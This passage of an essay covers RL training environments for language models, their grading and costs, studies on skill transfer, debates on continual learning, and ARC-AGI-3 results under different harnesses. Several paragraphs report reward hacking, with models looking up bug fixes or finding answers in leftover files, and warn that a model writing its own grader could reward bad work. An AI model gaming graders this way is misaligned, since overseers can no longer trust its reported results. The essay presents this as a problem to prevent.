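Robot makers have to find practice material in real homes, but companies that train language models can build much of theirs because a large share of office work happens in software, which engineers can copy. In a copied travel site or spreadsheet program, a model can fail thousands of times without affecting customers, much as OpenAI's simulated hand could drop its cube.

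This kind of training took off with OpenAI's o1, a model trained on maths and coding problems whose answers a program could check. AI companies have since extended it to many other kinds of work, and an industry that operates largely in private now supplies the training environments. Barber and Denain described the industry for Epoch AI in January 2026, after interviewing 18 people at AI laboratories and the start-ups that sell to them.

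### Copied websites, tasks and graders

A training environment for a language model consists of the actions the model can take, such as clicking, typing or running code, and the files and simulated programs that respond to them. A task adds a written instruction and a grader, usually a program, that scores each attempt for reinforcement learning.

One of Barber and Denain's examples is a copy of Airbnb with realistic listings, prices and filters. The task might be to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a certain city on certain dates. The model reads a structured description of each page and responds with clicks and text, and the grader checks its final answer. In a copy of Excel, the task might be to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. For coding, the environment is a software project with a known bug, and the grader runs the project's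 tests.

The cheapest flat on the live site may change from one hour to the next, so nobody could write down the right answer in advance. Site owners can also refuse to cooperate. Amazon has blocked most AI agents from its shop and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over its shopping tool. Copying the site avoids both problems. It also comes close to what Floridi calls ludification, because it turns a holiday search into a task with a fixed set of moves and an undisputed result.

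Copying a program well takes skill. One laboratory researcher complained that many suppliers have an AI write a buggy website that is useless for training. A good copy of an office program can support hundreds of tasks. A coding environment often contains only one task, because it is easy to set up another project.

### Useful pass rates and faulty graders

A task teaches the model something only if some attempts succeed and others fail. The reason lies in how the software uses the scores. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts the same task many times (DeepSeek used 64 attempts for its R1 model), and the software gives attempt i an advantage:

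Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of R) / standard deviation of R

Rᵢ is the attempt's score, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that task. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of 64 attempts score 1 and the rest score 0, the mean is 0.031 and the standard deviation is 0.174. Each success then has an advantage of 5.6 and each failure −0.18, so a success has much more weight in training than a failure. If all 64 fail, every score equals the mean, and the model learns nothing from the computation used for those attempts.

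Several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted tasks that the model passes at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts. At a 2% pass rate, the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or about 73%. At 0.1%, it is about 6%. Engineers might include a few tasks that the model always fails, since these can become learnable later, and drop tasks once the model passes them about 70% of the time. They also want the tasks to share skills and to increase smoothly in difficulty. This is a form of environment shaping in which much of the effort goes into choosing tasks.

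A pass rate of zero may also mean that the task is impossible, so suppliers have someone solve it without seeing the answer. The more common worry is reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing the task. A model asked to fix a bug might look up the solution online, or find it in a later version of the project that the engineers forgot to remove. Since RL strengthens whatever behavior scores well, a faulty grader can train the model to cheat. One founder said that a grader takes many rounds of checking. Models had become less prone to cheating over the previous year, but the interviewees still named preventing reward hacking as a top priority.

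Even a grader that nobody can cheat may miss differences in quality, because many programs can pass the same tests and an experienced engineer would prefer some of them to others. The suppliers also have to supervise the contractors who write the tasks and make sure they aren't having a language model write them. According to the founder of one supplier, finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work.

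### What one environment costs

Barber and Denain report prices of about $20,000 for a copied website and up to $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack. A task usually costs between $200 and $2,000. The laboratory must then pay for the computing. Suppose it buys a $20,000 copy with 200 tasks at $1,000 each:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Copied website | | $20,000 |
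| Tasks and graders | 200 × $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Computing | 200 × $2,400 | $480,000 |
| Total | | $700,000 |

The figure of $2,400 comes from Mechanize, a company that builds such tasks. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, assume that each attempt produces 500,000 tokens, that the model makes 64 attempts, and that computing is worth $15 per million tokens, the price that customers paid for xAI's Grok 4:

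500,000 × 64 × $15 / 1,000,000 = $480

They then assume that the laboratory uses each task in five training runs, which gives $2,400 per task. Barber and Denain present this figure as what laboratories spend, but it was a projection for the following year. In August 2025, attempts at advanced tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens, which puts the cost at about $480 per task over five runs. Erdil and colleagues multiplied this cost by five because the length of attempts had been growing fivefold each year.

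They conclude that laboratories should spend thousands of dollars on each task, since a cheap task would waste expensive computing. That conclusion would suit a seller of expensive tasks, but the reasoning is sound if models learn more from better tasks. The price of Grok 4 includes xAI's profit margin, so a laboratory with spare capacity may pay less than $2,400 for the computing.

Teaching a person to use an unfamiliar website costs far less than training a model to do it. If an office worker needs a week to learn and the employer pays $2,000 for that week, the $700,000 needed to train the model would train 350 people. An office of 20 could train its staff for $40,000, so training a model would make no financial sense. But all copies of the model gain the skill at once. Teaching a million workers would cost $2 billion, while training the model would add only seven cents to each use if its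 copies used the skill ten million times. As with a warehouse, the large fixed cost pays off only if there is enough identical work.

Laboratories evidently expect enough benefit from training environments to spend heavily on them. Contracts often cost six or seven figures a quarter, and The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. At the example's prices, $1 billion would buy about 4,500 copied programs with 200 tasks each, before the cost of computing. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, so environments were still a fairly small part of the industry's costs.

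### Patel's dilemma

Dwarkesh Patel, who thinks robots lack a good learner more than they lack data, makes a similar argument about office work. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he says he is confused by people who expect AGI soon and are also enthusiastic about this kind of training. His argument has four premises:

1. Laboratories are putting particular skills into their models in advance, such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel.
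2. People don't rehearse every program they might ever need, because they can learn it at work.
3. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, preparing these skills in advance is pointless.
4. If they won't, AGI is not near, because no set of prepared skills covers a whole job.

Patel uses "AGI" to mean something like a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge work. This is closer to the popular definition than to ARC Prize's, but he thinks a system would need human-like learning to automate that much.

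Patel supports the fourth premise with a conversation between a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist had been looking at slides and deciding whether each dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. The researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that they could easily train a model for it. Patel argues that the job contains hundreds of such small tasks, which depend on how that laboratory prepares its slides and change from day to day. If five technicians can each learn one of these tasks in a week, at $2,000 each, the laboratory spends $10,000 and could never justify an environment that costs $700,000.

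The third premise is weaker because it depends on what "soon" means. A company that expects models to be able to learn on the job three years from now can still profit until then from skills trained in advance. For the same reason, the laboratories' spending is weaker evidence of what they expect than Patel thinks. He argues that a company close to automating AI research wouldn't bother teaching its models to make consultants' slides. But it might do so to pay for the research, or because it isn't sure the research will succeed.

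Patel draws on a blog post by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025). Millidge compares the new industry to the era of expert systems, which were programs that encoded specialists' knowledge as hand-written rules. Today specialists instead supply worked examples and their reasoning, which the model learns to imitate. Millidge thinks covering all human knowledge this way would be slow and extremely expensive. The need for so many expert examples made him expect AGI slightly later, because it suggests that models still lack the core of learning.

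His main evidence is that Qwen3, a recent Chinese model, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better, which he attributes mostly to larger and better-targeted data. He admits he has no detailed evidence and suggests training a 2022 design and a 2025 design each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, with the same amount of computing, to see which change helps more.

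Even if the data explain most of the improvement, the comparison with expert systems may be unfair. An expert system could apply only the rules people wrote for it, whereas a trained model may also improve at tasks nobody prepared. Experiments are needed to determine how much it improves at those tasks.

### Does the practice carry over?

Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, in five text environments. WebShop is a simulated online shop, SearchQA involves answering questions with a search engine, and TextCraft is about crafting items in the game Minecraft. ALFWorld sets household chores, and BabyAI is a simple grid world. They trained a separate copy of each model in each environment, then tested every copy in all five. Scores run from 0 to 100 and average eight attempts per task.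 These are the changes for the larger model:

| Trained in | Change there | Average change in the other four | Best of the four | Worst of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | +57.9 | +4.8 | BabyAI, +12.2 | ALFWorld, −2.4 |
| SearchQA | +14.9 | +5.9 | WebShop, +18.5 | ALFWorld, −9.8 |
| TextCraft | +47.3 | +6.7 | BabyAI, +11.0 | SearchQA, +1.0 |
| ALFWorld | +65.4 | +3.1 | BabyAI, +5.9 | SearchQA, −1.6 |
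| BabyAI | +21.8 | −3.2 | TextCraft, +5.6 | WebShop, −18.3 |

On average, training added 41 points in the environment where the model practised and 3 points elsewhere. The smaller model gained 51 points where it practised and 3 elsewhere. Effects on other environments varied widely, as practice at searching raised the shopping score by 18.5 points, but practice in the grid world cut the shopping score from 28.6 to 10.3.

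The skill carried over much better within one environment. When Xi and colleagues trained the larger model only on WebShop's easy tasks, its score on the hard ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5. The pattern is similar for household robots, which perform better in a new home than on a new chore. Learning one shop's controls helps a model find more difficult products there, but helps it much less with tasks in a kitchen.

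Liu, Guan and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran a similar study with Llama 3.1 8B in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*. They trained the model in one of four environments at a time, tested it in the other three and repeated each experiment three times. In their preliminary experiments, scores in the other environments fell as the score in the training environment rose, so they looked mainly for ways to limit this drop.

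The most realistic environments were not the most useful. Training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped more in a simulated science laboratory than training on ALFWorld's household chores did, although the chores look much more like laboratory work. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the amount of information Sokoban gives the model to sort through and the long plans it requires. To test the role of information, they added irrelevant details to what the model saw during training, and transfer consistently improved. OpenAI's team had likewise varied the simulated cube so that its network would not depend on one exact version.

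Having the model reason step by step during RL also helped preserve its other skills, even where it didn't raise the score in the practised environment. Training on demonstrations before RL protected the skills they covered, but made performance in other areas drop significantly during RL. The team still needed demonstrations for the science laboratory, where the original model almost never succeeded, and even extensive RL didn't change that until the team had trained it on expert examples. This is another instance of the all-failing task problem, and one reason experts still have to supply worked examples.

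*Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?* (2025) reports a more positive result. The researchers gave a model a code interpreter, a tool that runs short programs, and trained the model only on maths problems. It then used the tool effectively on reasoning problems in other fields. The tool was the same throughout, and the researchers had designed a standard interface and a scoring rule to encourage transfer. The result supports the idea that a general tool is worth learning once, but it doesn't show that a model can learn to use an unfamiliar tool by itself.

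What a model already knows also matters. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of RL environments, reports that training on maths, code and science transfers well, probably because models have already read so much about these subjects, while training on abstract logic brings little benefit elsewhere. It also describes a case where training only on very hard maths problems improved a model's maths but made its accuracy collapse on a simpler coding test. One of the founders Barber and Denain interviewed said that maths doesn't transfer as well to other skills. Both could be right if maths training helps more with other exam-like problems than with office work.

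These experiments are strong evidence that practice in any one environment doesn't make a model generally capable. They are weaker evidence about what the largest laboratories do, since both transfer studies of interactive environments used small models and trained them in one environment at a time. Xi and colleagues found that training in several environments, in sequence or mixed together, gave better overall results with little forgetting. But models trained this way still need to be tested on environments left out of training. The most useful experiment would be to train models on 10, 100 and 1,000 environments, much as Physical Intelligence varied the number of homes, and measure how many attempts each model needs to learn a new one.

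### Replies to Patel

Some of Patel's critics expect that experiment to succeed. A reader's comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* suggests that training on enough varied environments might give models a general ability to act, much as training on internet text gave them general knowledge. The resulting model could work out what to do in an unfamiliar situation and keep notes as it went. Excel would then be one of many exercises that laboratories use to teach models how to learn. The transfer experiments so far give this idea modest support at best, but none of them used anything like thousands of environments.

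Another reply is that having every copy of a model learn the same program on the job is wasteful when the laboratory could teach it once. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers and terminals, but answers that most jobs depend far more on the particular company than people realise. In a later essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he adds that developers can spread the cost of training over billions of sessions, so even extremely inefficient training can make money. How widely this argument applies depends on the job, since some jobs consist mostly of common tasks and others involve unfamiliar problems every day.

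Notes might substitute for learning on the job, because a language model can use the text it is given, called its context, without any change to its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Patel objects that this is like teaching the saxophone by having each beginner try once, fail, and add advice to the notes for the next. However long the notes become, no beginner will play well on the first attempt.

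The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is less sure. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, his reply to Patel's June 2025 essay, he points out that a model can have hundreds of thousands of tokens of notes, look up far more, and write itself new tools. Patel had complained that a coding assistant kept undoing an improvement they had made together because it no longer had the explanation. Mowshowitz suggests adding a comment to the code, as a programmer would, to explain why the improvement should stay.

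Both are right about different kinds of knowledge. A note works well for a client's preferences or the reason behind a piece of code, but badly for the knowledge in Polanyi's paradox, which people have but can't put into words. Learning an instrument mostly involves that kind. The macrophages fall in between, because the biologist may be unable to describe the difference, yet a few labelled pictures in the model's context might be enough to convey it.

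Ryan Greenblatt, whose response Mowshowitz reproduces, thinks that RL itself could work much like human learning. A person at work notices that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague says so, and adjusts. A model could do the same and update its weights. Greenblatt thinks current models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each attempt, but he regards both as differences of degree that are shrinking.

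Patel thinks the difference in learning from each example is too large for that. By his estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood, while the largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. At 10 trillion the ratio is 50,000, and at 100 trillion it is 500,000. He also argues that bigger models won't close the gap. The Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to training results in 2022, gives a model's prediction error as

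L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants. When a developer divides a computing budget optimally between N and D, the N term is about 0.82 times the D term. An infinitely large model would make the N term vanish, so the D term could grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error. D could then shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5. Patel rounds this to 10, which is far smaller than 50,000.

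The calculation is correct, but it applies to a model learning language from scratch. A trained model can draw on its earlier training when given a new task, and can sometimes learn from a few examples in its context. The expert-data industry is better evidence for Patel's argument, because laboratories still hire hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add, whereas an educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language.

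AI systems might also take over this work. In the same comment, the reader imagines thousands of copies of a model that identify which skills they lack, build the environments and train in them. The copies might need a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn each skill, but as a group they could still learn faster. The reader concedes that this wouldn't work for something like winning a war, which nobody can practice a thousand times.

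Coding agents already do part of this work for robots, and office software should be easier because it is already code. The grader is the difficult part. If experienced suppliers need many rounds to make one that a model can't cheat, a model that writes its own grader could easily reward itself for bad work. This is Greenblatt's problem of self-judgement, and automating everything else would make it more serious.

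The most ambitious reply is that current training only has to produce an AI researcher, which would then discover how to make models learn as people do. Patel finds it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century. The reader answers that such a system only has to speed up ordinary research, so that work that would otherwise take 5 to 15 years might take 1 to 3. Partly for this reason, Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who also responded to the June essay, gave even odds that flexible learning on the job would arrive by the end of 2028, while Patel had said 2032. They disagree about how much research depends on the ability that models lack, and neither has measured this directly.

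### How the essay has held up

Patel looks mostly right about continual learning, in which a model keeps learning during use and retains what it learns. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, expected the problem to be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said it might not be as difficult as it seems. But in August 2026, Patel's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* still described continual learning as something to come, with models that pass text files from one session to the next.

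Cursor, which makes a programming tool, may have the closest thing to continual learning in commercial use. It gathers data from many users of its autocomplete model and uses the data to update the model's weights. Patel had predicted that laboratories would release something they called continual learning in 2026, and that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. Cursor's updates fit that prediction of partial progress, since a programmer still can't teach the model one firm's habits in an afternoon.

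More frequent releases can also look like continual learning. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* (2025) predicted that companies would periodically release new versions from long RL runs. Users would notice steady improvement, but each version would stop learning when it shipped, and none would have learned from a user's corrections.

Patel underestimated the laboratories' revenue. In December 2025 he put it four orders of magnitude below the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn in a year. By 2030 he expected revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars and significant progress on continual learning. *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (Reuters, 2026) and *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Axios) suggest a combined rate of about $135 billion a year. Both reports rely on unnamed sources, and an annual rate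 can differ from a year's actual revenue. But $30 trillion in wages is about 220 times $135 billion, far less than the factor of 10,000 that Patel's estimate implies.

This growth came before models could learn on the job as people do, so skills prepared in advance must be worth more than the essay implied. Patel acknowledges this in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, where he takes the laboratories' revenue as a sign that training models on common tasks is enormously valuable. The fourth premise of his dilemma still holds, because $135 billion is a very small share of what people earn for such work.

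Models also got much better at long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates the task length at which a model fails half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gave 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20%. By May, METR listed an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and 16 hours is about the limit of what its tests can measure reliably.

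A model can manage such tasks without learning anything that lasts. Interconnects suggests that RL mainly makes the separate steps more reliable, and that prompts and longer running times then join them. As with Figure's robot and the scattered toys, a small gain on each step can greatly raise the success rate on whole tasks. A test task also has to contain everything the model needs, so that anyone can score it. A 16-hour result is therefore little evidence of whether the model would be better at the job after a month. Patel wrote that models were becoming impressive as fast as the optimists predicted but useful only as fast as the sceptics predicted. The revenue of 2026 fits his claim about usefulness badly.

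Companies may have reasons to introduce continual learning more slowly than the technology allows. Patel notes in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* that a safety test before release means much less if the model changes every day, and that users might deliberately teach it something malicious. Interconnects compares a model that constantly learns from its user to TikTok's feed, but with access to far more private conversations. It prefers a memory of past chats that leaves the model's weights unchanged.

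### Sutton and Javed's alternative

Richard Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", thinks the field has this backwards. In a 2026 interview, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says nobody used to need the term "continual learning" because all learning was continual. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that keep learning from their own experience.

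The big world hypothesis holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, if only because it contains other agents. An agent's knowledge must therefore be a rough approximation, and the best approximation for one workplace will be wrong for another. Any simulator that people write is also simpler than the world. On this view, a copy of Airbnb can teach a model to use Airbnb, but no collection of copies will cover everything the model meets later, so it has to be able to learn in those new situations.

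Sutton calls it a big mistake to rely on synthetic data, meaning data that programs or models generate for training. Javed argues that producing this data still depends on engineers, and that people decide which data are good, so their expertise limits progress. For example, someone using simulation to train a drone to steer by echoes, as a bat does, would first have to find experts who could work out what to simulate. They would not need those experts if the drone learned from its own flights.

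The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that several newer self-driving companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Javed answered that large teams had to build those simulators, find out where they differed from real roads and correct them. He accepts simulation but wants the agent to learn the simulator from experience, so that it can make the corrections itself. His question about the engineers' holiday is a good practical test, because it measures how much human work the next task needs. AI systems that built sound environments and graders on their own would also pass it.

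Javed says the obstacle to continual learning is in the algorithms. Updating a whole network on one new example damages much of what it had learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Cursor avoids this by averaging over many users, but a single worker with one stream of experience can't. Sutton calls the problem "totally curable" and proposes two changes.

One is to give every weight its own step size. Training changes a weight by

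wᵢ ← wᵢ − αᵢgᵢ

where gᵢ is the direction and strength of the correction for weight i, and αᵢ is the step size. The system would learn the step sizes along with everything else. Most would become tiny, which would protect old knowledge, while a few stayed large enough for the weights concerned to absorb something new.

The other change is meant to keep a network from gradually losing its ability to learn. A network starts with random weights, and Sutton thinks training gradually uses up the variety they provide. His group's algorithm, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training determines which are useful. He and Javed also want agents to form their own abstractions and plan with them, as a traveller thinks about a flight without planning each muscle movement. Sutton says he knows of no system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it,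 apart from cases such as board games where people supply the rules.

Javed doesn't think developers could simply apply these algorithms to an existing language model, because the network has to learn its step sizes from the beginning. He also expects results to get worse before they get better, and says this is one reason large laboratories, which have products to sell, won't try. He may be right, but if results are expected to get worse first, slow progress at Oak Lab will be hard to tell apart from failure.

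The company aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed admits this is currently impossible, since storing the parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. Sutton expects computers to become a hundred times as efficient in five to ten years. At his rate of one doubling every 18 months, a hundredfold gain would take the full ten years, and efficiency would rise only tenfold in five.

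Sutton does not expect every agent to start from nothing, because an owner could copy an agent that has learned something useful and let each copy keep learning in a different place. This would keep the main economic advantage of today's training, which is that people pay for a skill once, and each copy could also learn the practices of its own workplace, such as how a particular laboratory prepares its slides. Oak Lab has yet to show an agent that can do this. In a small early test, researchers could teach an agent ten office programs one after another, with no new environments or graders, and check whether it learns the tenth faster than the first and can still use the first.

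## ARC-AGI-3 and the software around a model

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, puts a model into unfamiliar software, though only small games, and measures how much practice it needs. It is the third ARC Prize test built on Chollet's idea of skill-acquisition efficiency. The best models scored below 1% at first. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on what the software around it allowed it to remember.

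### Games without instructions

Each game takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. As *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains, the player gets no instructions and has to work out the goal as well as the rules. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and should try to win.

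The public game tu93, for example, is a kind of maze. New players press keys to find out what moves and where it can go, and have to guess what counts as finishing. The maze also has guards, so players need to learn what happens in a fight. Some enemies patrol, so a safe route may become unsafe a few moves later. A good player forms a small theory of the game that predicts the next picture, and revises it when the prediction is wrong.

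A wrong theory can make a model fail later, because later levels build on earlier ones. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of the game ka59 in 37 moves while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required precise shape matching, and the model failed because of that theory. In another game, it identified that movements were mirrored, then invented a rule about drilling.

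The designers tried to give people and machines the same starting knowledge. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and require only that the player understand things like solid objects, symmetry, gravity and the idea that some objects pursue goals. They also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

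ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. This is true in the sense that some people can solve each game, but a typical person fails some of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter with it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

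### How the score counts practice

The score compares the number of actions a model uses with a human baseline, which is roughly the median among the people who completed the level. If h is the baseline and a is the model's number of actions, the score for a completed level is

S = min(1.15, (h/a)²)

An unfinished level scores zero. The score squares the ratio of baseline actions to the model's actions, so a model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% instead of 50%. The cap of 115% stops one lucky shortcut from distorting the result. The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the ratio after capping it, which would allow 132%. However, the paper's text gives the maximum as 115%, as does *VISTA* (2026), which describes a visual harness for the same games.

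Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on, and the score for the whole game is

E = min(weight of completed levels / total weight, weighted average of S)

In a game with six levels, the weights add up to 21. A model that completes the first five at the human pace scores 15/21, or 71%. If it takes twice as many actions on each of them, it scores 0.25 × 15/21, or 18%. The final score is the average over all games.

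Counting actions penalises blind search. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) describes an early version of the test that ranked players by levels completed and used action counts only to break ties. A player could take up to 96,000 actions in a single game. The winner was a small neural network that learned which actions changed the picture and then tried a great many of them. ARC Prize now stops a model once it has used five times the median number of actions humans take on a level.

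The test covers Chollet's four parts unevenly. It limits the priors a game requires, uses games unlike existing ones to raise the generalisation difficulty, and measures experience as actions within the game. Its scope is narrow because every game is a grid puzzle. The score also ignores what the model practised before the test and how much it thinks between moves, though that thinking is expensive. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per attempt plus $5 for each game they solved.

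### From half a percent to 99.9%

ARC Prize's main results come from 55 "semi-private" games, which it keeps off the internet but has to send to companies' servers when it tests their models.

| Month (2026) | Model | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, as rescored in April | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official, no tools | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.78% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
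| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

Opus 5 might have scored higher than 30.16% at another reasoning setting, but ARC Prize had time to test only one (*Claude Opus 5*, 2026). The official prompt also changed. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, which reported a score of 1.5%, links to a new wording that explicitly invites the model to carry notes forward. The earliest scores are therefore not perfectly comparable with later ones, though the new wording is unlikely to explain a rise from under 1% to 62.7%.

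Astra also played efficiently. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it beat the human baseline on 96% of levels and used 51.7% fewer actions per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people, even when the models succeeded. It now finds that once a frontier model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

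### What the two harnesses keep

Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from the same model playing the same games. The two setups differ in how much of its own history the model can use when it chooses its next move.

Models like Astra reason privately before they reply. In the Standard harness, the model loses this reasoning after every action and keeps only the notes it wrote in its visible reply. OpenAI's July article, which examined the official harness before Astra's release, also found that the software dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history can hold only about 42 grids. People need about 50 actions for one level of the public game vc33, so a model playing at their pace could lose the record of how the level began.

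The Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer built for managing long conversations. For Astra, OpenAI's software preserves the model's private reasoning between moves, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation grows too long, the software summarises it, a process OpenAI calls compaction. The adapter doesn't tell the model anything about the games.

ARC Prize published scores for every level of reasoning effort:

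| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly matters with the adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. The adapter runs were also cheaper at every setting.

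The bottom row of the table is odd because, in the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort some of that thinking becomes private and is lost. If so, preserving private reasoning can't fully explain the adapter's effect, since the adapter also raised the score with no reasoning from 35.2% to 96.7%, when there should have been little or no private reasoning to preserve. Summarising old moves instead of deleting them may matter just as much.

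Astra wrote good notes in its replies. In s5i5, a game in which clicking certain cells lengthens, shortens or turns coloured parts, it recorded each control's position and wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", where the numbers after the verbs stand for colours. But it didn't always keep what it would need later.

### Is memory part of the system?

In July, after GPT-5.6 Sol had scored just 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, OpenAI argued that the official harness tested an impaired version of the system. On the 25 public games, Sol scored 13.3% with that harness. With retained reasoning and compaction, it scored 38.3% and produced a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool. Without them, Sol had to work out the game afresh at every move.

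The argument is good, and the comparison with human testers makes it stronger. The testers remembered what they had been thinking one move earlier, whereas a model in the Standard harness loses its reasoning after each move and keeps only its notes.

The first argument against harnesses is that people can hide a lot of help in them. ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on the whole public set. In a variant of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. In another game, the model scored 0% with or without it. The help depended on what the researchers knew about the games, so it didn't carry over to a game that worked differently. ARC Prize wants to measure the model's intelligence separately from that of the engineers who prepared it.

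Compaction differs from a benchmark-specific harness because OpenAI's engineers designed it for long conversations of every sort, and nobody has to redesign it for the next game. Chollet accepted this distinction in his reply to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He rules out harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but considers general settings fair if any customer can use them. He noted that comparisons might not be equal when companies use different settings, but would accept this if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

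The headline in The Decoder shows why scores should be reported with their settings. Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, which ARC Prize deliberately made easier, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from the semi-private ones, so the scores don't establish that either model beat the other. TNW corrected a similar comparison in its coverage of Astra's launch, between 99.9% with the adapter and Sol's 7.8% without it.

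By September ARC Prize had decided to report results from both harnesses. In its view, one compares models under the same minimal interface, and the other measures how well a model does with the memory its maker designed for it. It still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which provides all the necessary information and leaves the model to decide what to write down.

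That last requirement is harder to defend, because where a company runs its software is a poor guide to skill. ARC Prize can't see what happens on a company's own servers, so it already allows models to use hidden tools there. If OpenAI had moved its memory software to its own servers, the Standard score might have been close to 99.9% with no change in what the system could do. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that the best general ideas will move from outside harnesses into the models, as step-by-step reasoning did.

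Compaction adds no human work per game, so 99.9% is the fairer measure of how well OpenAI's system learns these games. The Standard result is still useful because it shows that Astra doesn't yet reliably decide for itself what to remember, which a person at work has to do all day.

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not make Astra AGI, because the games, unlike most jobs, are closed worlds with fixed rules and a definite end. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the model with which AGI arrived. ARC Prize calls Astra a step change but does not claim that it is AGI. Live Science also reports a warning that the record scores depend on heavy prompt optimisation, but ARC Prize mentions only memory features in its account of the adapter.

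Other harness builders have made larger claims on weaker evidence. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with the company's own open-source harness, compared with 30.16% without one. The significance of that score depends heavily on which games were used. To show how little a public score proves, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human players' moves.

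### Practice on similar games

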